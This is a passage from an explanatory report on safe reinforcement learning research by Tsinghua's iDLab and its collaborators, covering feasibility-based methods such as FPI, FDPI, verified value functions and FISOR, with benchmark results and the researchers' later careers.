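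They also object to how the method behaves outside the feasible region. Suppose a robot starts in a forbidden zone with h = 0.3. One policy leaves at once, and another stays inside forever at h = 0.2. Both have V = 0.3, so the training objective doesn't distinguish between them. V also gives a weak learning signal, because reducing any violation other than the worst leaves it unchanged. Ganai and colleagues replace it with the discounted sum of all future violations, which is lower for the policy that leaves. They prove that, in systems without randomness and with γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy under their objective will return to the feasible region if any policy can.

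They compared the methods on six simulated tasks, with randomness in the policy, the environment or both. On a task where a robot had to press the right buttons among moving obstacles, Yu's method earned slightly more reward than theirs but had more than three times the violations. Yu's method had high reward and high cost on a ball-rolling task, and low reward and low cost on a driving task. Feasible actor-critic, with its limit set to zero, was generally safe but earned little reward.

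The comparison somewhat favours the newer method because it measures total violation, which that method minimises, while Yu's method minimises the worst single violation. The tests also include randomness, which Yu's method assumes is absent. When Ganai and colleagues gave Yu's method their own probability estimate but kept its safety value, total violation remained very high. This suggests that the safety value, and not just the randomness, accounts for much of the difference. For a car, though, the worst violation may be the right measure, since one crash at speed matters more than several slight breaches of a safety margin.

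### Proving that a learned region is safe

Both groups learn their regions from samples, so neither can rule out a mistake in a state that training missed. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) addressed this by proving the region correct in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. Yujie Yang of iDLab worked on it with Li, Liu and two others at Carnegie Mellon, and Yang and colleagues published the journal version in 2025.

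The proof works even if V is inexact. It requires that every state in the set where the network's output is zero or less satisfies h(x) ≤ 0, and that the policy leads from every state in the set to another state in the set. A system that starts in the set then never leaves it, and so never breaks the constraint. The set may be smaller than the policy's true feasible region.

Yang and colleagues can check these conditions for infinitely many states because each neuron in the network is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off the whole network is a linear function. If the policy, the constraint and the equations of motion also consist of linear pieces, the search for a counterexample becomes a mixed integer linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. A solution is a state that violates one of the conditions. If the solver proves that none exists, the region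 is correct throughout the chosen range of states.

The solver finds only one counterexample at a time, so a faster search first looks for them in large batches, and further training corrects the network on each batch. This correction tends to shrink the region, sometimes to nothing, so the training also adds back states that satisfy the constraint and enter the region in one step. The team also trained the networks to have fewer linear pieces. With this change, the final check for a simple drone took 2.9 seconds, whereas training and checking without it had exceeded a two-hour limit.

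The method succeeded on all nine test systems, which had between two and six state variables. Five of them show the range:

| System | State variables | Time for correction and proof | Share of feasible states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 94% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 186 s | 75% |
| Cart with a balanced pole | 4 | 255 s | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 646 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 859 s | 40% |

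The proof matters because an unverified network can mark an unsafe state as safe. In 2024 Liu and others used an unverified value network to keep a real robot dog from hitting obstacles. Yang and colleagues later found a starting state that this network marked as safe, but from which the same policy broke the constraint. Their verified network marked that state as unsafe.

The guarantee has a narrow scope. Seven of the nine systems have nonlinear equations of motion or constraints, so the team replaced these with small neural networks, and the proof applies to the replacements, not the real machine. Eight of the nine used simple linear controllers. The value networks had only two layers of 32 neurons, and the computation needed to check them typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Even the lane-keeping car drives at constant speed with no other traffic. The method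 is far from being able to handle the kind of junction that IDC does, or a robot with 76 sensor readings.

### Where the four went

Ma finished a master's degree at Tsinghua in 2022 and left for a doctorate at Harvard under Na Li, where Ma's research moved towards diffusion policies like the one in DSAC-D. That work is mainly about what kinds of behaviour a policy can represent and how to train it, rather than safety constraints. Yu joined Jia Pan's group in Hong Kong and turned to robot manipulation, so safe RL is no longer Yu's main subject either.

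Chen continued to work with iDLab after Ma left, co-writing a 2023 paper with Yang and Li on learning barrier certificates without a model of the system. Liu has worked on the subject the longest, from the 2014 safety index to the verified value function. Liu also remained connected to iDLab after Ma left. Yang's paper lists Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute as a second affiliation, and a US National Science Foundation grant partly funded the work.

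## Safe learning by iteration and from recorded data: Yang and Zhan

Ma's and Yu's methods use Lagrange multipliers to balance reward against safety. In theory the final policy is safe, but violations can rise and fall many times during training. Yujie Yang and co-authors, including Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, looked for a procedure in which every round leaves the policy at least as safe as before. Zhan also worked with Yang on safe offline RL.

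### Three steps, repeated

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, started from policy iteration, a textbook algorithm that alternates between calculating how much reward a policy earns and changing the policy to earn more. Feasible policy iteration (FPI) adds a step in the middle. Each round does the following:

1. It calculates the current policy's expected reward from every state.
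2. It finds the policy's feasible region.
3. It changes the policy. Inside the region, the new policy takes the action with the most reward among those that keep the system in the region. Outside, it ignores reward and takes the safest action.

Suppose the braking car's current policy never brakes harder than 4 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs a 50 m gap to stop, so a car with 49 m is outside the region. Full braking at 8 m/s² for a tenth of a second slows that car to 19.2 m/s with 47.0 m left, and the current policy then needs only 46.1 m. The 49 m state therefore joins the region. No state drops out, because the new policy never takes a car out of the old region.

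Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks and that reward inside it never falls. They also prove that the region approaches the largest possible one, and that the error in the underlying feasibility function shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to cut the error to 1% of its starting value. Their result for reward is weaker because it compares the policy only with the best one that stays inside the starting region. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, no randomness in the system, and exact calculation at every step. A neural network can only approximate those calculations, so the version for continuous systems has no such guarantee.

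### Counting the steps to a violation

FPI can find the region with the constraint decay function, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Control Barrier Functions With Feasible Region Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*:

F(x) = γᴺ

N is the number of time steps before the first violation when the system starts in state x and follows the policy. If x already violates the constraint, N is 0 and F is 1. If no violation occurs, N is infinite and F is 0. The car with the 24 m gap touches the obstacle after 2 seconds, or 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, and h first exceeds zero at step 21. With γ = 0.99, F is 0.99²¹, or about 0.81. With a 10 m gap, the violation occurs at step 6 and F is about 0.94.

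A network can learn F one step at a time, because F(x) is 1 in a violating state and γF(x′) everywhere else. Discounting does less harm than in Yu's method, where it made the safety value of this same doomed car negative. Here 0.99ᴺ stays above zero for every finite N, so in theory the boundary of the region is exact.

The drawback is that F is never negative, so small errors leave a network's output slightly positive almost everywhere. Yang and colleagues therefore count a state as feasible if F is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, that includes states 230 or more steps from a violation. This threshold is sound if unavoidable violations always happen in fewer than 230 steps, as they do for a car under full braking but may not for a machine that slowly overheats.

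They tested FPI on four small control problems: following another car, keeping in lane, swinging up a pendulum and flying a simulated drone round a circle. It broke no constraint from any tested starting state in three training runs, while each of the four rival methods failed on at least one problem. Judging by the reported percentages, each problem was tested from only about 15 to 24 starting states, so this is modest evidence for "zero" violations. FPI closed at least 90% of the gap in reward between a random policy and model predictive control on three problems, and 75% on lane keeping. On four Safety Gym tasks, violations came close to zero but didn't disappear.

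Yang and colleagues first posted the paper in April 2023 and last revised it in March 2025. In between, *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, by Qin, Yang and colleagues, adapted the idea to tasks with a goal, because much of a feasible region may be safe but useless for reaching the goal.

### The safety paradox

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the remaining violations in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. A network uses examples of violations to learn where they happen. As the policy gets safer, these examples become rare, the estimate of F gets worse, and the policy enters states that the network wrongly marks as safe. In their FPI runs, violating samples made up less than 1% of the stored data on nearly every task, and bursts of violations continued to the end of training.

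A random walk shows how the estimate gets worse. Suppose a system starts ten steps from an obstacle and at each step moves one closer or one further away. If it moves closer 90% of the time, it hits the obstacle after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. If a safer policy cuts the 90% to 60%, the average rises to 50 steps and the standard deviation to about 35. With γ = 0.97, as in the experiments, a single run's estimate of F then has a typical error of about 61% of the true value, up from about 8%.

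Yang and colleagues prove a more general result about states that are far from a violation but will eventually reach one. Under mild conditions, such as a limit on how far the system can move in one step, a safer policy makes N more variable, which raises an upper bound on the error in F. A higher bound doesn't prove a larger error, and this bound is loose because part of it stays the same however many runs the learner averages, even though the average of unlimited runs would be exact. Their random-walk calculation also overstates the effect. For a fixed chance of moving closer, they calculate that the variance of N grows with the inverse square of the share of violating samples. The variance does grow as that share falls, but only with its inverse, because the variances of independent steps add up.

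Their remedy, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy to cause violations. Once the running share of feasible samples passes 95%, this policy collects half of the new data. The total amount of data stays the same, so FDPI gets no advantage from extra samples.

The second policy visits dangerous states far more often than the main one would, so its data are reweighted to correct for this. If the main policy would choose an action with probability 0.1 and the second policy chose it with probability 0.5, the action gets a weight of 0.2. The weight of a later state is the product of the weights of all the actions that led to it, so three such actions in a row give a weight of 0.008. The training limits how far the two policies can differ to keep the weights from vanishing. The correction is approximate because it uses only the route the system took to a state, and other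 routes may lead there too.

The tests covered 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five runs each. Four of the tasks show the pattern. Each entry gives the average number of violating steps per episode over the last tenth of training, with the return in brackets:

| Task | SAC with a multiplier | DSAC-T with a fixed penalty | FPI | FDPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goal | 0.09 (14.66) | 0.58 (24.65) | 0.61 (26.45) | 0.09 (25.77) |
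| Point robot, push box | 2.27 (14.48) | 0.38 (21.13) | 0.78 (19.05) | 0.44 (22.71) |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.00 (2,681) | 0.01 (2,752) | 0.01 (2,787) | 0.00 (2,620) |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.10 (5,213) | 0.05 (5,229) | 0.09 (5,351) | 0.01 (5,270) |

Across all 14 tasks, FDPI had the fewest violations of the nine methods, and its return and FPI's were nearly tied for the highest. On most tasks, its stored data had about ten times as many violating samples. On the four tasks where the team measured errors in F, the errors clustered more tightly around zero. These results support the explanation better than the theorem does. But FDPI still had some violations, and on the box-pushing task Duan's DSAC-T with a simple penalty did about as well. More deliberate violation isn't always better. When the team let the second policy start at a feasible share of 50% instead of 95%, average violations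 on eight tasks rose about sevenfold, though from a very low level.

### Exploring without violations

FDPI is suitable only for a simulator, because its second policy is meant to crash. Safe equilibrium exploration, Yang's method for learning on a real machine, must work without any constraint violations.

For each state and action, its model lists every next state that might follow. The feasible zone contains an action only if all of its listed outcomes are safe and leave a safe action available. Inside the zone the learner can try everything, so it replaces each list with the one true outcome. Shortening the lists outside the zone depends on an assumption called Lipschitz continuity:

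distance between outcomes ≤ L × distance between starting points

A starting point here is a state together with an action, and L is a fixed number. Suppose a car's brakes deliver between 6 and 8 m/s², and a test at 10 m/s shows that a tenth of a second of braking slows the car to 9.3 m/s. At 11 m/s, a speed the car has never tried, the model allows any result from 10.2 to 10.4 m/s. If L is 1, the result can be at most 1 m/s above 9.3, so the test rules out everything above 10.3 m/s and therefore any braking weaker than 7 m/s². If L is 1.2, the limit is 10.5 m/s and the test rules out none of the results the model allows.

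Yang and colleagues' experiments were just as sensitive to L. In a simple task where a point moves along a line, exploration found all of the largest possible zone when L was 1.73 or 1.90, but only about 1% of it when L was 2.00. Engineers rarely know the true L, and an estimate that is too low can rule out the truth and make exploration unsafe.

With the default settings, exploration found 100% of the zone for the moving point, 52% for a pendulum and 96% for a unicycle steering round an obstacle. For the first two, the team gave the algorithm an exact model near the resting position. Without it, exploration of the moving-point task stopped after one round with 0.04% of the zone. All three systems had two or three state variables on a coarse grid. The computing time can grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so doubling that number could multiply the time by eight. Yang and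 colleagues suggest using neural networks for larger systems, but have not yet shown that the method stays safe with them.

### Learning from recorded data

In offline RL, the learner can't check what an action missing from the data would have done. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) addresses this with a method called FISOR. Yinan Zheng and Jianxiong Li, both at Zhan's institute, were joint first authors, and Yu, Yang and Shengbo Eben Li were co-authors.

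FISOR uses Yu's safety value, the worst future constraint value, but estimates it for the best possible policy instead of the current one. This gives the largest feasible region that can be learned from the data. The simplest way to estimate this value is to take the minimum over all actions, but that favours unrecorded actions that look safe only because of network errors. Q-learning overestimates values for the same reason, except that it takes the maximum.

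FISOR therefore uses only recorded actions and fits V with a lopsided error, which counts an action safer than the current estimate nine times as much as a more dangerous one. Suppose half the recorded actions in some state have a safety value of −5 and half have +1. An ordinary average would be −2, but the lopsided fit gives −4.4, close to the value of the safest action. If only one recorded action in a hundred has the value −5, the fit gives +0.5, and the state counts as infeasible even though the data contain a safe action. The estimated region therefore depends on how often the recorded drivers or robots acted safely. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that too little data could hurt performance.

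Once the region is fixed, the policy learns by weighted imitation of the recorded actions. Inside the region, actions that would leave it get no weight, and the rest get more weight the more reward they bring. Outside it, the weight goes to actions that reduce the worst violation ahead. The policy is a diffusion model, as in DSAC-D, which helps it change behaviour sharply at the boundary. At run time, it draws 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted danger. The region, the reward estimates and the policy don't depend on one another in a loop, so errors can't circulate between them as they can in Yu's method.

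Removing the separate goal outside the region raised the average cost from 0.58 to 6.53 times the permitted limit on one task, in which a car had to press buttons among obstacles.

Zheng and colleagues compared FISOR with six other methods on 26 tasks from DSRL, a standard benchmark for safe offline RL. Only FISOR kept its average cost within the limit on every task. On 20 of them it also had the highest return of any method within the limit. On the other six, a rival that also met the limit earned more. Returns are on the benchmark's normalised scale, and a cost of 1 is the limit:

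| Task | FISOR return | FISOR cost | Best rival within the limit | Rival return | Rival cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0.89 | 0.00 | CDT | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.89 | 0.00 | CDT | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Ball, run | 0.18 | 0.00 | CDT | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Car, run | 0.73 | 0.14 | COptiDICE | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Drone, run | 0.30 | 0.55 | CDT | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Car, circle | 0.40 | 0.11 | TREBI | 0.49 | 0.73 |

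CDT predicts actions from a target return and cost, COptiDICE reweights the recorded data, and TREBI is another diffusion method. In four of these tasks, the rival method got a higher return by using more of the permitted cost, while FISOR is designed to avoid any cost. On the car and drone running tasks, the rival method was safer and also had a higher return. Even where FISOR won, its return was sometimes poor. On a swimming task, it was the only method within the cost limit, but its return was −0.04, against 0.38 for plain imitation of all the data.

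The benchmark's standard for "safe" is also looser than FISOR's own goal of zero violations. The limit was 10 units of cost per episode on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the others. FISOR averaged 3.5 units on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, or 0.35 of the limit. That is far below its rivals, but the paper's claim that FISOR can guarantee safety holds only in the sense that its average cost stayed under the limit.

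### FISOR as a yardstick

Newer papers mostly use FISOR as a baseline. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares against FISOR's public code at a cost limit of 5. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stress-tests its own method by adding a direct comparison with FISOR under the stricter limits that Zheng and colleagues had used.

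*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), which deals with datasets that contain few violations, describes two later methods, LSPC-O and CAPS, as similar to FISOR. LSPC-O also aims for no violations. CAPS has a similar lopsided fit and weighted imitation, but it can work under different cost limits. FISOR can't, which is a disadvantage for a user who can tolerate some cost in exchange for reward. The similarity doesn't prove that either method came from FISOR, since the lopsided fit comes from IQL, an earlier offline algorithm.

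*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (November 2026) still used FISOR as a baseline. Like FISOR, its method, FOCAL, uses the feasibility of individual states in training. The paper points out that the benchmark measures only average cost per episode, not whether a method obeys the constraint in every state.

### Yang's and Zhan's posts

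Yang earned a bachelor's degree in automotive engineering at Tsinghua in 2021 and stayed for a doctorate. The February 2026 paper on safe equilibrium exploration still describes Yang as a doctoral student there. Yang also has a continuing link with Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University. The two co-wrote a 2024 paper on verifying neural barrier functions, and Liu's lab lists Yang as a contributor on its project page *State-wise Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*. Automatic publication lists are unreliable for Yang because the name is common. ML Anthology's *Yang, Yujie* page, for example, mixes these papers with a speech dataset by a different Yujie Yang.

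Zhan was at Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when FISOR came out in 2024. The 2025 revision of the FPI paper lists only the Tsinghua institute as his affiliation. Part of FISOR's funding came from Haomo.AI, a Chinese self-driving company.
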